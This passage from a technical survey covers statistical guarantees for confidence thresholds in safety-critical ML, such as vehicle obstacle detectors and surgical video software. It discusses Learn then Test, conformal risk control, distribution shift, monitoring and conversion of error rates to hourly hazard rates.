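The proposal removes a hard philosophical question, but it doesn't reduce the data needed by much. To show at a confidence level of 95% that the threshold catches at least 99% of misses, the developer needs 299 misses, all of them caught. A detector that labels one obstacle in a thousand "clear" would have to meet about 299,000 obstacles to produce that many. Showing the resulting miss rate of one in 100,000 directly takes about 300,000 obstacles. Measuring diagnostic coverage saves data only if the developer provokes misses, for example with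 artificial fog, and the threshold catches provoked misses as often as natural ones. The second condition is optimistic, because fog is more likely than a sharp image of an unfamiliar obstacle to lower the detector's confidence.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Every rejected prediction slows the vehicle down, so the developer wants the loosest threshold that meets the target. The following procedure finds it while correcting for the extra chances of a lucky pass that come with trying several thresholds:

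1. List the candidate thresholds before checking which predictions are right.
2. For each candidate, count the accepted predictions and the errors among them, using labeled images that played no part in training, and compute an upper bound on the error rate.
3. Require a higher confidence level for each bound, to correct for the number of candidates.
4. Use the loosest threshold whose bound is within the target. If there is none, accept no predictions.

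The errors in step 2 can be limited to whichever kind matters, such as missed obstacles. In the table, the developer has 20,000 labeled images, five candidates, and a target of 0.001 for the accepted error rate.

| Threshold | Accepted | Errors | Upper bound at 95% | Upper bound at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 6,000 | 0 | 0.00050 | 0.00077 |
| 0.999 | 10,000 | 2 | 0.00063 | 0.00084 |
| 0.99 | 14,000 | 5 | 0.00075 | 0.00094 |
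| 0.95 | 16,000 | 8 | 0.00090 | 0.00109 |
| 0.9 | 18,000 | 20 | 0.00161 | 0.00184 |

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the permitted 5% chance of a mistake by the number of candidates. Each of the five bounds must then hold with 99% confidence. The lowest threshold that passes is 0.99, which gives 70% coverage.

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) replaces the fixed list of thresholds with a binary search. The algorithm sorts the images by confidence and tests a threshold in the middle. If the error bound is within the target, it tries a looser threshold, and otherwise a stricter one. With 20,000 images the search takes 15 steps, so each bound is allowed a fifteenth of the total permitted chance of being wrong. The algorithm assumes nothing about the confidence score, but if the score ranks the images badly, there may be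 no threshold with a bound near the target.

Geifman and El-Yaniv report a guaranteed error rate of 2% on ImageNet at almost 60% coverage, with 99.9% confidence, counting a prediction as right if the correct label was among the network's five best guesses. On CIFAR-10 they report a guaranteed 1% at about 78% coverage, also with 99.9% confidence, but the CIFAR-10 counts don't support that much confidence. In the data used to choose the threshold, about 31 of some 3,900 accepted predictions were wrong, and the paper's own formula then gives a bound of about 1.5%. Even without correcting for the search for a threshold, the counts support a 1% limit with only about 89% confidence. The threshold still seems reasonable, since the error rate on a separate set of about 5,000 images was 0.92%.

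*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gives the general form of this procedure. For each candidate threshold, the developer tests the hypothesis that its error rate exceeds the target, and certifies the threshold if they can reject that hypothesis. With a chosen probability, say 95%, all certified thresholds meet the target simultaneously, so the developer can pick among them by any criterion, even one computed from the same data.

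The framework also permits fixed-sequence testing, which is less wasteful than Bonferroni's correction. The developer starts with the threshold most likely to pass, usually the strictest, tests each one in turn at the full 95% confidence, and stops at the first failure. This needs no correction because a bad threshold can be certified only if the first bad one in the sequence passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%. In the table, the thresholds from 0.9999 to 0.95 pass and 0.9 fails, so the developer can use 0.95 and accept 80% of predictions instead of 70%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes that the method works well when the error rate falls more or less steadily as the threshold rises.

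The method of Angelopoulos and colleagues can also control several error rates together, accepting a threshold only if it meets every target. They demonstrated this on an object detector, with guaranteed limits on box overlap, the share of objects found, and coverage. For the obstacle detector, a developer could set one limit for missed pedestrians and another for false alarms that trigger hard braking.

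### Guarantees on average and guarantees for one calibration set

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) describes a cheaper method with a weaker guarantee. It adds one imaginary worst-case example to the calibration data, the labeled data used to set the threshold. It then picks the loosest threshold at which the average loss, including that example, stays within the target. For the remaining error rate, the rule is:

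(errors + 1) / (images + 1) ≤ target

With 20,000 images and a target of 0.001, the developer can allow 19 errors. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, the guarantee holds on average over both the calibration data and the next input. If many developers each drew their own 20,000 images and allowed the full 19 errors, their remaining error rates would average 0.001, but about 47% of them would have a detector with a rate above 0.001. A developer who wants to be 95% sure that a particular detector meets the target can allow only 12 errors.

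A guarantee that holds only on average over possible calibration sets gives little assurance to an assessor, who is judging one detector calibrated on one set. Uddin and colleagues reject such guarantees for safety-critical use because they permit frequent violations in individual deployments. Both Learn then Test and Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm aim for a stronger guarantee, which holds with high probability for the calibration set the developer used.

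Conformal risk control also assumes that a stricter threshold never increases the loss. The remaining error rate satisfies this assumption because raising the threshold can only remove errors. The share of staged obstacles that the detector misses also satisfies it, but the accepted error rate does not. For example, if one of the ten highest-ranked predictions is wrong, a threshold that accepts only those ten has an accepted error rate of 10%, while a looser threshold that accepts 1,000 predictions with the same single error has a rate of 0.1%.

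This gap is serious because *Conformal Risk Control* proves that, without the monotonicity assumption, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. One repair replaces each loss with the largest loss at that threshold or any stricter one. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) explains how this restores the guarantee, but *Conformal Risk Control* warns that the repair is useful only if the original loss was nearly monotone. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead derives the guarantee from the algorithm's stability, which is roughly how little its result depends on any single example. Monotone losses are one case in which the algorithm is stable. For a developer who only wants to bound the accepted error rate, Learn then Test is the more direct choice.

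### Two applications from 2026

In a routing study published in March 2026, Uddin and colleagues test whether calibration matters once a threshold comes from counted errors. Their simple model is a single decision tree, and the larger model has 1,500 trees. The gate's decision to accept the single tree's prediction is bad if that tree's error exceeds the larger model's by more than a set tolerance. They set the threshold using about 300 calibration examples, and the guarantee holds without any assumption about the gate's score.

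Uddin and colleagues then recalibrated the score in several ways and repeated the experiment on 35 datasets, with a limit of 20% on bad acceptances. At one tolerance, beta calibration cut the ECE from 0.184 to 0.060, while coverage went from 44.6% to 42.1% and the rate of bad acceptances from 9.1% to 8.5%. A perfect gate would have accepted 74% of inputs. They attribute the actual gate's lower coverage to weak ranking, since it ranked an acceptable input above an unacceptable one only 58% of the time. They conclude that calibration affects how much the gate accepts and how stable the threshold is, but not whether the guarantee holds.

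Even this may overstate the effect of calibration. Any recalibration that preserves the order of the scores, such as temperature scaling with two labels, leaves the available combinations of coverage and error rate unchanged, so the procedure should select the same inputs before and after recalibration. The small drop in coverage probably comes from details of the experiment.

The guarantee has a weak point in how the algorithm chooses a threshold. It starts at the loosest one and continues past failures until one passes. Uddin and colleagues cite fixed-sequence testing to justify not correcting for testing several thresholds, but that method stops at the first failure. With a 10% limit on bad acceptances, the measured rate exceeded the limit in 7 of 34 cases, or 21%, against a nominal 10%. They attribute the excess to the small number of accepted calibration examples and to borderline cases.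 The missing correction may also have contributed, but the 21% isn't clear evidence of that, because the test sets were small and the 34 cases exclude those in which the gate accepted nothing, which count as successes under the guarantee. Over all 210 combinations of dataset and tolerance, the share is about 3%.

A comparison method in the same study did much worse. It predicted how much worse the single tree would be on each input, added a safety margin large enough for 80% of all inputs, and accepted the input if the total was within the tolerance. Bad acceptances exceeded the 20% limit in 57 of 102 cases. This happened because selecting inputs with low predictions also selects those on which the prediction is too optimistic, so a guarantee over all inputs does not carry over to the accepted ones. With a more flexible predictor, bad acceptances exceeded the limit in 72% of cases.

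*SafeGround* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2026) applies threshold selection to software agents that click on a computer screen, where a wrong click might approve a payment. The models it studies output a position but no confidence, so SafeGround samples ten answers for each instruction and measures how widely the positions scatter. If the scatter is below a threshold, the agent clicks. Otherwise, it hands the task to a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro. SafeGround sets the threshold using a 95% binomial bound.

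On ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of professional software screens, Holo1.5-7B found the right spot 52.4% of the time and Gemini 53.3%. Together they reached 58.7% when at most 34% of the clicks Holo made itself were allowed to be wrong. Wang and colleagues tested limits from 34% to 50%, so the results show a gain in accuracy but are little evidence of safety at one error in a thousand. For another model, GTA1-7B, no threshold met a limit below 46%. Its scatter ranked right clicks above wrong ones only 63% of the time, compared with 75–82% for the other five models.

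SafeGround also picks the loosest threshold that passes, without correcting for the search. Wang and colleagues report that the error rate, averaged over 100 random splits of the data, stayed below the limit. But the guarantee is about how many splits exceed the limit, which can't be determined from the average.

### Uncertainty wrappers

All the bounds so far are averages over accepted predictions, which can hide a subgroup with a high error rate. Uncertainty wrappers, described in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022), give each region of the operating domain its own bound. A decision tree splits the domain by factors that people can understand, such as rain, darkness or distance. The developer then counts the errors in each region on data not used to build the tree, and computes an upper bound on the error rate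 at a chosen confidence level. In operation, the wrapper looks up the bound for the current image's region. A second model, which might use GPS coordinates, estimates the probability that the vehicle has left its operating domain, and the wrapper combines this probability with the bound.

If the obstacle detector missed none of 4,000 obstacles in dry daylight, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate there would be 0.00075. If it missed 6 of 1,000 in rain at dusk, the bound would be about 0.012. With a limit of 0.001, the vehicle would act on a "clear" output in dry daylight and always slow down in rain at dusk. This method doesn't use the model's confidence, although a developer could include it as another factor in the tree.

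One drawback is that the estimate jumps at the boundaries, so a pedestrian at 14.9 meters may get a very different figure from one at 15.1 meters. Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother alternatives on pedestrian detection in a driving simulator. All five softened the jumps but were harder to interpret and slower to compute. The most promising was the random forest, which averages the estimates of many decision trees.

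Data is the other constraint. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) describes wrappers for small neural networks that identify types of blood cell. The wrappers were calibrated at a confidence level of 99% on about 2.3 million measurements, and any region with fewer than 200 measurements for one cell type, or 50 for the other three, was removed. Even with no errors, a region of 200 measurements supports an upper bound of only 2.3% on the error rate, and a region of 50 only 8.8%. A bound of 0.1% would take 4,603 error-free measurements in every region. The measurements also came from 33 blood samples, so they are probably no more independent than video frames of the same obstacle.

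The multiple-testing problem also arises with many regions, so an assessor who needs every region's bound to hold should ask for a correction here too.

### Where calibration is still useful

A tested threshold gives the vehicle a fixed rule for when to accept a prediction and when to use the fallback. But the harm the fallback could cause changes with the traffic around the vehicle. A calibrated probability of an obstacle lets the vehicle compare the expected harm of driving on with that of braking in each situation, whereas a developer with only a ranking would have to choose and test a separate threshold for every kind of situation.

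This use requires quantifying the harms. Geifman and El-Yaniv doubt that this is possible in many applications, such as disengaging an autopilot. Jaeger and colleagues see a more modest role for calibrated scores that people read directly, as when a doctor is told that a diagnosis has an 80% chance of being right.

Calibration also matters when a system combines several sources. Aravantinos and Schlicht note that probabilities are a basic tool of data fusion in robotics, and that uncertainty could help decide between components that contradict each other. Suppose that 0.5% of scenes contain an obstacle, and that for one scene the camera gives a probability of 2% and the radar gives 5%. Both figures are above the base rate, so each is evidence for an obstacle. If the two sensors err independently, Bayes' rule combines them into a probability of about 18%. But if only 0.2% of the scenes that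 the camera scores at 2% contain an obstacle, the correct combined probability is only about 2%. A ranking of camera images by how suspicious they are doesn't determine how much weight to give the radar. The developer can still put a threshold on the combined probability and count the errors above it on fresh data. A calibration error then makes the combination less useful but doesn't invalidate the measured bound.

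## Distribution shift between test and operation

Calibration error and the number of errors above a confidence threshold both depend on the mix of scenes in the test data. Distribution shift is a difference between that mix and the one the vehicle meets in operation. Counting errors directly removes the need for calibration, but the result applies to operation only if operation resembles the test. *ShiftGuard* (2026), which certifies confidence thresholds for image classifiers with exact binomial bounds, limits its guarantee to images drawn from the same population as the calibration data and excludes arbitrary shift.

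### Three kinds of shift

Under covariate shift, some kinds of image become more common, but the chance that a given image shows an obstacle stays the same. Under label shift, obstacles become more or less common, but obstacles and clear roads look the same as before. Under concept shift, the chance that a given image shows an obstacle changes.

Covariate shift can make a calibrated detector overconfident. Suppose that, among test predictions with a confidence of 0.99, 90% come from daytime scenes, where 0.2% are wrong, and 10% come from night scenes, where 8.2% are wrong. The average error rate is 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 8.2% = 1%, so the detector is calibrated at this confidence. If half of the predictions at this confidence come from night scenes in operation, the error rate rises to 4.2%, though no scene has become harder. A detector calibrated separately for day and night would stay calibrated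 under this change, but perhaps not under a change in some factor the developer had not considered.

Label shift changes how often obstacles appear but not what obstacles and clear roads look like. It therefore multiplies the odds of an obstacle behind an accepted "clear" by the same factor as the overall odds of an obstacle. Suppose obstacles appear in 1% of test scenes and an accepted "clear" is wrong 0.1% of the time. If obstacles appear in 3% of scenes in operation, the overall odds rise from 1/99 to 3/97, a factor of 3.06. The odds behind an accepted "clear" then rise from 0.001/0.999 to about 0.00306, which means an accepted "clear" is wrong about 0.31% of the time.

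The miss rate, which is the share of obstacles the detector misses, doesn't change under label shift. This is another reason to measure misses on staged obstacles. But if obstacles become three times as common, the number of misses per hour also triples, so the developer needs an up-to-date estimate of how common obstacles are.

Concept shift is the worst case. Suppose a dark patch on the road is almost always fresh tar in the test region, and the detector correctly labels such images "clear" with a confidence of 0.9999. In another region, many identical-looking patches are open holes. The images and confidences are the same, but the error rate on them could be as high as 100%, and no measurement from the test region can rule this out.

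Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, compared label shift and concept shift on a model that sorts requests to a virtual assistant and should be right on at least 90% of the requests it accepts. When requests outside the assistant's scope rose to 30% of the total, precision with the old thresholds was only 75.3%. Correcting for the exact change in proportions raised it to 93.5%, but the model then accepted only 45.5% of requests. Concept shift could not be corrected from the inputs alone. With a shift of 5%, recalibrating on new labels restored precision to 91.3% at about half the coverage, and with a shift of 10% the recalibrated model accepted nothing.

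### Two general bounds

If the developer can limit the size of the shift, two bounds limit its effect. Here, a case is an image together with its correct label.

If no case is more than B times as common in operation as in the test, the remaining error rate grows at most B-fold:

remaining error rate in operation ≤ B × remaining error rate in the test

Under pure covariate shift, it is enough that no image is more than B times as common.

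The second bound uses the total variation distance, d, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the test and operation give to any set of cases. The accepted and wrong cases are one such set, so:

remaining error rate in operation ≤ remaining error rate in the test + d

In the day and night example, the night share rises from 10% to 50%, so the ratio B is 5 and the total variation d is 0.4. For predictions with a confidence of 0.99, the ratio bound on the error rate is 5% and the total variation bound is 41%. The actual error rate is 4.2%. The ratio bound is usually more useful for strict targets. If the remaining error rate in the test is 0.00045, B = 2 gives a bound of 0.0009, while a total variation of only 0.001 gives 0.00145, more than three times the test rate.

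Both bounds apply to errors as a share of all inputs. The error rate among accepted inputs also depends on coverage in operation, so if coverage halves, the bound on that rate doubles.

*Conformal Risk Control* proves a bound that allows each calibration example to come from a different distribution and sums the total variation distances between those distributions and the operational one. With 20,000 examples, each from a distribution at distance 0.0001, the sum is 2, so the bound is useless. If all the examples come from a single distribution, its distance d from the operational distribution needs to be added only once.

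B can be large even when d is small. Suppose a new bridge appears in 1% of operating scenes but only one in a million test scenes. Then d is about 0.01 and B is about 10,000. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) constructs an example of this kind. It concentrates part of the operating data in an ever smaller region, so that the ratio grows without limit while the total variation stays stable.

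### Why the size of a shift is hard to verify

Vehicles collect unlabeled images easily, but a developer cannot estimate B or d from these images alone if concept shift is possible, because they contain no information about it. If more of the dark patches are holes than before, the footage still looks the same. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a related kind of guarantee. Methods without new labels may be justified if the developer has verified what kind of shift occurred, but under unrestricted shift someone has to label a sample from the new setting.

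Even if the developer could rule out concept shift, d would be hard to estimate. Two sets of photographs almost never share an image, so the developer has to compare summaries, such as brightness or the features computed by a network. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) recommends statistical tests of this kind for detecting covariate shift. But the difference between summaries can never exceed the difference between the images themselves, so it gives only a lower limit on d, and the safety argument requires an upper limit.

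Measuring the shift precisely also takes a lot of data. Even if the developer knew that only the share of foggy scenes could change, and that it was about 1%, estimating that share to within 0.0001 would take about 3.8 million independent images from the test and as many from operation.

B, the largest ratio of a scene type's share in operation to its share in the test population, depends on the rarest scenes. If a type of scene is absent from 20,000 test images, its share of the test population could be anywhere from zero to about 0.015%. If that type makes up 0.1% of scenes in operation, B is at least 6.7 and could be infinite.

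Developers can sometimes limit the ratio between operating and test frequencies instead of measuring it. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) deals with shift caused by a system's own change of behavior and makes the ratio between the old and new behavior an adjustable setting. A fleet operator could similarly restrict night driving to 20% of scenes, twice the share in the test. This caps the ratio for darkness at two but does not limit it for other conditions that change.

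A developer can also treat B as hypothetical. *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (2024) notes that sensitivity analyses commonly assume limits on this ratio. If the test shows a remaining error rate of 0.00045 and the target is 0.001, the claim holds for any B up to 2.2. An assessor can then judge whether a shift of that size is plausible, but this does not measure the actual shift.

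### Correction by reweighting

Reweighting is meant to correct the test result for a known shift. It weights each test image by how common such images are in operation relative to the test. Suppose the test in the day and night example contains 9,000 daytime predictions with 18 errors and 1,000 night predictions with 82 errors. In operation, night scenes rise from 10% to 50%, so each night error counts as 5. Daytime scenes fall from 90% to 50%, so each daytime error counts as 5/9. The weighted total is 82 × 5 + 18 × 5/9 = 420 errors in 10,000 predictions, which gives the correct rate of 4.2%.

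This works here because only the mix changed and the weights are known. In practice the weights are the main difficulty. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* assumes known weights in its extension to shifted data and notes that estimating them adds an error that a full guarantee would have to control. *Conformal Policy Control* describes computing the weights for complex data as the main obstacle to using such methods.

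Reweighting also needs test examples of everything that occurs in operation. If the test set contains no images of the new bridge, no weight can correct for it. *Weight Clipping* shows that even with exactly the right weights, a method can fall short when a few calibration examples carry most of the total weight.

Less extreme weights still make the result less certain. By a standard approximation, the 10,000 weighted predictions in the day and night example are only as informative as about 3,600 unweighted ones, because the 1,000 night predictions largely determine the result. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) notes that weighted losses may have no upper limit under shift, so their variability depends on the weights.

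### Measured calibration under shift

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made the first large comparison of calibration under distribution shift. They trained classifiers on images, text and advertising data, then measured calibration on increasingly distorted inputs. For the two main image datasets, they used 16 types of distortion, such as blur, each at five intensities. For the advertising data, they replaced some input values at random.

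The table shows the ECE over all distorted versions of each dataset. Each ensemble averages the outputs of ten separately trained networks.

| Dataset | Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No adjustment | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| CIFAR-10 | Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet | No adjustment | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
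| ImageNet | Temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| ImageNet | Ensemble | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| Advertising | No adjustment | 0.041 | 0.097 | 0.135 |
| Advertising | Temperature scaling | 0.055 | 0.113 | 0.149 |
| Advertising | Ensemble | 0.044 | 0.100 | 0.141 |

Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted images and mild distortions, but its calibration error rose sharply as the distortion increased. On the advertising data it was worse than no adjustment. Ensembles did best on the images, but even their lower-quartile calibration error on ImageNet is 22 times the 0.001 error rate that a confidence threshold of 0.999 is supposed to guarantee.

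Inputs unlike anything in the training data caused larger errors. When Ovadia and colleagues tested networks trained on handwritten digits with images of letters, most methods classified the letters as digits with high confidence. In a test on DNA sequences, they mixed ten types of bacteria from the training data with 60 types that were not in it. Even the best method was right on fewer than 65% of its predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9.

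*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites later evidence that larger models and more pretraining data tend to improve both accuracy and calibration on shifted data. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as a change in scanner or hospital patients. Models adapted from large pretrained ones were consistently better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch, and ensembling improved calibration further.

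For single models, the most effective adjustment was adding a small number of unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration data, which improved calibration under shift even for medical scans. But it sometimes made calibration on unshifted data substantially worse, and for ensembles it often worsened calibration under shift too. A developer who doesn't know how much operating conditions will differ from the test therefore can't know which adjustment is best.

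Shift can also damage the ranking of predictions by confidence, which a measured threshold relies on. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) tested classifiers on distorted photographs and on cancer images from a different hospital system. As the shift grew, accuracy at each level of coverage fell further below what an ideal ranking would achieve, because the inputs left after rejecting low-confidence ones were no longer mainly easy.

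A confidence threshold can sometimes keep working when the inputs change. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, asked an older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, 300 questions about videos, first with up to 18 frames per video and then with six. The median stated confidence was 0.9 both times, and Ortiz concludes that confidence does not track the available evidence. Yet the threshold correctly rejected more questions with six frames, reducing coverage from 63.7% to 53.7%, and the error rate among accepted answers stayed at about 9%. With only about 160 accepted answers, though, the true error rate with six frames could have been between about 5% and 14%.

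### A vehicle detector moved to new conditions

The closest published test to the running example is in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026). Their detector finds cars using data from LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. It consists of four networks and rejects a bounding box if the networks disagree too much about its position or have too little confidence that it contains a car. The target is a limit on the share of accepted boxes that are wrong, calculated for each LiDAR frame and then averaged over frames. A wrong box can make the vehicle brake unnecessarily or misjudge where a car is.

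Patel and Jung chose thresholds with Learn then Test in one condition and applied them unchanged in another. They moved thresholds between near and far cars, between clear weather and rain, and between two datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, each with its own trained detector. For each move, they used a 95% confidence interval to judge whether the result in the new condition met the limit, exceeded it, or was inconclusive.

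When every frame was counted as independent, thresholds chosen for a 10% limit failed to meet it after moves to far distance and to rain in at least four of five random splits of the data, for at least one of the two measures of uncertainty. With a 1% limit, thresholds failed in all five splits after the move from nuScenes to KITTI. The thresholds that did meet the 1% limit after a move accepted at most 29% of the correct boxes. Most of this loss came from the strict limit, since thresholds chosen in the new condition accepted only slightly more. At limits of 0.1% and 0.01%, no threshold met the limit, even in its original condition.

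Frames from the same recording are not independent. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead of frames, only five of 240 results were conclusive, all at the 10% limit. Under the zero-failure rule, their test needs at least 368 independent recordings in rain, none with a wrong accepted box, to show that the 1% limit holds. The nuScenes validation data contain 24 daytime recordings in rain, which were also needed to choose thresholds.

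A common measure of ranking quality, the chance that a correct box outranks a wrong one, improved in both shifts even though acceptance errors increased. In the frame-level results for rain, it rose from 84% to 86%. But wrong boxes rose from 33% to 42% of all boxes and were distributed differently across frames, and the average share of wrong boxes among accepted ones rose from 9% to 17%. Between nuScenes and KITTI, ranking quality rose from 75% to 90%, but the old threshold accepted about 25% of the wrong boxes instead of 8% because the uncertainty values were on a different scale.

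Patel and Jung also give a partial remedy. If every frame belongs to exactly one condition, the overall rate is the average of the conditions' rates, weighted by how common each condition is, so it can't exceed the highest of them. A threshold that meets the limit separately in clear weather and in rain therefore meets it for any mix of the two, as long as the rain in operation resembles the rain in the test.

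### A surgical check without one vendor or country

Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026), in *When accuracy hides risk*, studied software for gallbladder removal and tested what happens when a whole vendor or country is missing from the calibration data. Before clipping any structure, the surgeon should expose the anatomy well enough to meet three criteria, together called the critical view of safety. The software analyses the video and either confirms this view or asks the surgeon to check again, and the dangerous error is a false confirmation.

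The dataset contained 1,000 videos from 54 institutions in 24 countries, each showing the 90 seconds before the first clip. Three experts from a pool of 20 rated each video, and a majority vote on each criterion decided whether the view was sufficient. Xiang and colleagues call a video "disputed" if the majority found the view insufficient but one expert found it sufficient.

For each second of video, a neural network estimates the probability that each criterion is met. The software multiplies the three probabilities, takes the lowest product over the last three seconds, and confirms the view if this value reaches a threshold. The standard threshold limits false confirmations to 10% of insufficient videos on average. But disputed videos look most like sufficient ones, so the errors concentrate among them. On the development data, the standard rule falsely confirmed 21% of disputed videos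 and 6% of the other insufficient ones.

Xiang and colleagues therefore used Learn then Test to certify a stricter threshold on 700 videos. The threshold had to keep false confirmations at or below 10% among all insufficient videos, among disputed ones, and in each of six large vendor and country groups. It also had to limit premature confirmations. The procedure checks each limit with a binomial test and loosens the threshold until any test fails. If all its assumptions hold, all the limits hold at once with 90% confidence. The certified threshold was 0.66 on the log-odds scale, which is coincidentally also a probability of about 0.66. The same threshold applies to every video, so the software doesn't have to recognize disputed ones in operation.

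Before downloading the labels of the 300 test videos, Xiang and colleagues fixed the models, thresholds and analysis plan. The results were:

| | Standard threshold | Certified threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient videos falsely confirmed | 25 of 238 | 7 of 238 |
| Disputed videos falsely confirmed | 8 of 39 | 2 of 39 |
| Sufficient videos confirmed on time | 35% | 10% |

Two errors in 39 videos do not prove that the error rate is below 10%, because the 95% upper bound is 15%. For one vendor included in the certification, five of 36 insufficient videos (14%) were falsely confirmed at the certified threshold. That result could be due to chance, but it does not show that the rate is below 10%.

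The test data also contained an unplanned label shift. Sufficient videos fell from 29% of the development data to 21% of the test data, and disputed videos fell from 27% to 16% of the insufficient ones. A change in proportions alone does not affect the false-confirmation rate among disputed videos or the obstacle detector's miss rate, but it does affect how far a surgeon can trust a confirmation. With the certified threshold, 30 of 38 confirmations were right in development and 8 of 15 in the test. The drop is in the direction expected from label shift, but the counts are small.

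In a separate experiment on the development data, Xiang and colleagues removed all videos of one vendor or country from the calibration data, computed a new threshold, and applied it to that group's disputed videos. They repeated this for all 21 vendors and countries with a disputed video. The certified thresholds falsely confirmed 12 of 238 (5%), and the standard ones 49 of 238 (21%). Most disputed videos count twice in these totals, once for their country and once for their vendor, so the results are not independent.

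This result is encouraging, but the test was mild. Both rates are nearly the same as when calibration included every group, which suggests that the vendors and countries did not differ much for this network. The network had also trained on other videos from the missing groups, which were excluded only from calibration. A hospital with equipment absent from the training data would be a harder test.

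Xiang and colleagues state that no finite-sample guarantee covers their system exactly as deployed, partly because videos from one hospital are not independent and partly because of the label shift. The method also needs enough data in every group. A limit of 10% on the error rate, at 90% confidence, requires at least 22 videos per group, with no errors on any of them. For the obstacle detector, a limit of 0.001 would require 2,302 obstacles for each kind of road or weather.

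### Monitoring in operation

A developer who can't rule out a shift in advance can try to detect it in operation, most directly by labeling a random sample of recent decisions and counting the errors. Suppose the accepted error rate doubles from 0.001 to 0.002. To detect this 95% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the developer needs about 17,000 labeled decisions. A large fleet makes that many decisions in seconds, but people have to label them, and the vehicles keep driving while they do.

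In the experiments by Priye and colleagues, monitoring was too slow to protect requests the model had already accepted. It detected a concept shift of 2.5% within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

Monitoring without labels is faster but detects only changes in the images or in the confidences. It might detect that night scenes have become more common, and the developer could then raise the threshold or stop night driving. It can't detect that a larger share of dark patches are holes. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that the error rate is unchanged.

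### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Another safeguard checks each image separately and triggers the fallback if the image looks unlike the training data. Such a detector could catch the first unfamiliar obstacle, before the statistics change.

In *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions*, Eilers, Burton and colleagues (2023) trained several agents to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles in a simulated 10 by 10 grid, then added one obstacle of a new kind. A detector raised an alarm if the agents disagreed strongly about the next move. Agents can also disagree because two routes are equally good, so an improved version subtracted the disagreement that remained when a familiar obstacle replaced the new one.

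Without a detector, the chance of moving into the unknown obstacle was 4.2%. The simple detector reduced this to 0.39% and the improved one to 0.25%, with false alarm rates of about 11%. For a vehicle that makes one decision per second, that rate would mean around 400 unnecessary slowdowns an hour. The improved detector also needed information about which obstacle was new in order to replace it, and this information isn't available on the road. Eilers and colleagues leave finding a suitable familiar scene to future work.

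Developers can bound the false alarm rate of a detector for unfamiliar inputs by collecting as many familiar images as they need. They can't bound its detection rate the same way, because nobody can draw a representative sample of unfamiliar inputs. If a detector catches all 299 unfamiliar obstacles in a test, the binomial bound puts its detection rate above 99% with 95% confidence. That bound applies only to the population those obstacles came from, so a test with mattresses and deer gives no bound for a fallen power line.

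Detecting unfamiliar inputs is also not enough to detect danger. A detector may raise an alarm at harmless snow on a roof and miss a hole that looks like a familiar dark patch. Eilers and colleagues write that a safety argument needs a detector that finds the new inputs that increase risk, accurately and early enough for the system to reach a safe state. Their simulation supports this for one kind of new obstacle. Kläs and colleagues assume that the component always fails outside its intended conditions, so they do not rely on its performance there. The developer must then estimate how often the system leaves those conditions, usually with the help of expert judgment.

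## From error per decision to hazard rate: two published calculations

The bounds discussed so far limit errors per prediction, whereas the standards limit dangerous failures per hour. Three factors connect the two:

hazard rate = safety-relevant decisions per hour × chance of an accepted safety-related failure × chance that nothing downstream catches it

A decision is safety-relevant if a wrong output could lead to the hazard. For the obstacle detector, each encounter with an obstacle counts as one such decision, so the second factor is the miss rate. The third factor covers whatever could still prevent the hazard after a miss, such as a radar or an attentive driver.

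### One miss in a thousand as an hourly rate

The table applies a miss rate of 0.001 at different decision rates. The last two columns show the largest share of misses that the rest of the vehicle can let through while keeping the hazard rate within the upper limits for SIL 1 and SIL 4, the least and most demanding levels of IEC 61508.

| Safety-relevant decisions per hour | Misses per hour | Share let through, SIL 1 | Share let through, SIL 4 |
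|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 3,600 | 3.6 | 1 in 360,000 | 1 in 360 million |

The last row is based on one safety-relevant decision per second and gives the same factor of 360,000 as the first comparison with the standards. At ten encounters an hour, a fairer assumption for many roads, the detector misses an obstacle every 100 hours, and the rest of the vehicle has to catch 999 of every 1,000 misses to reach even SIL 1.

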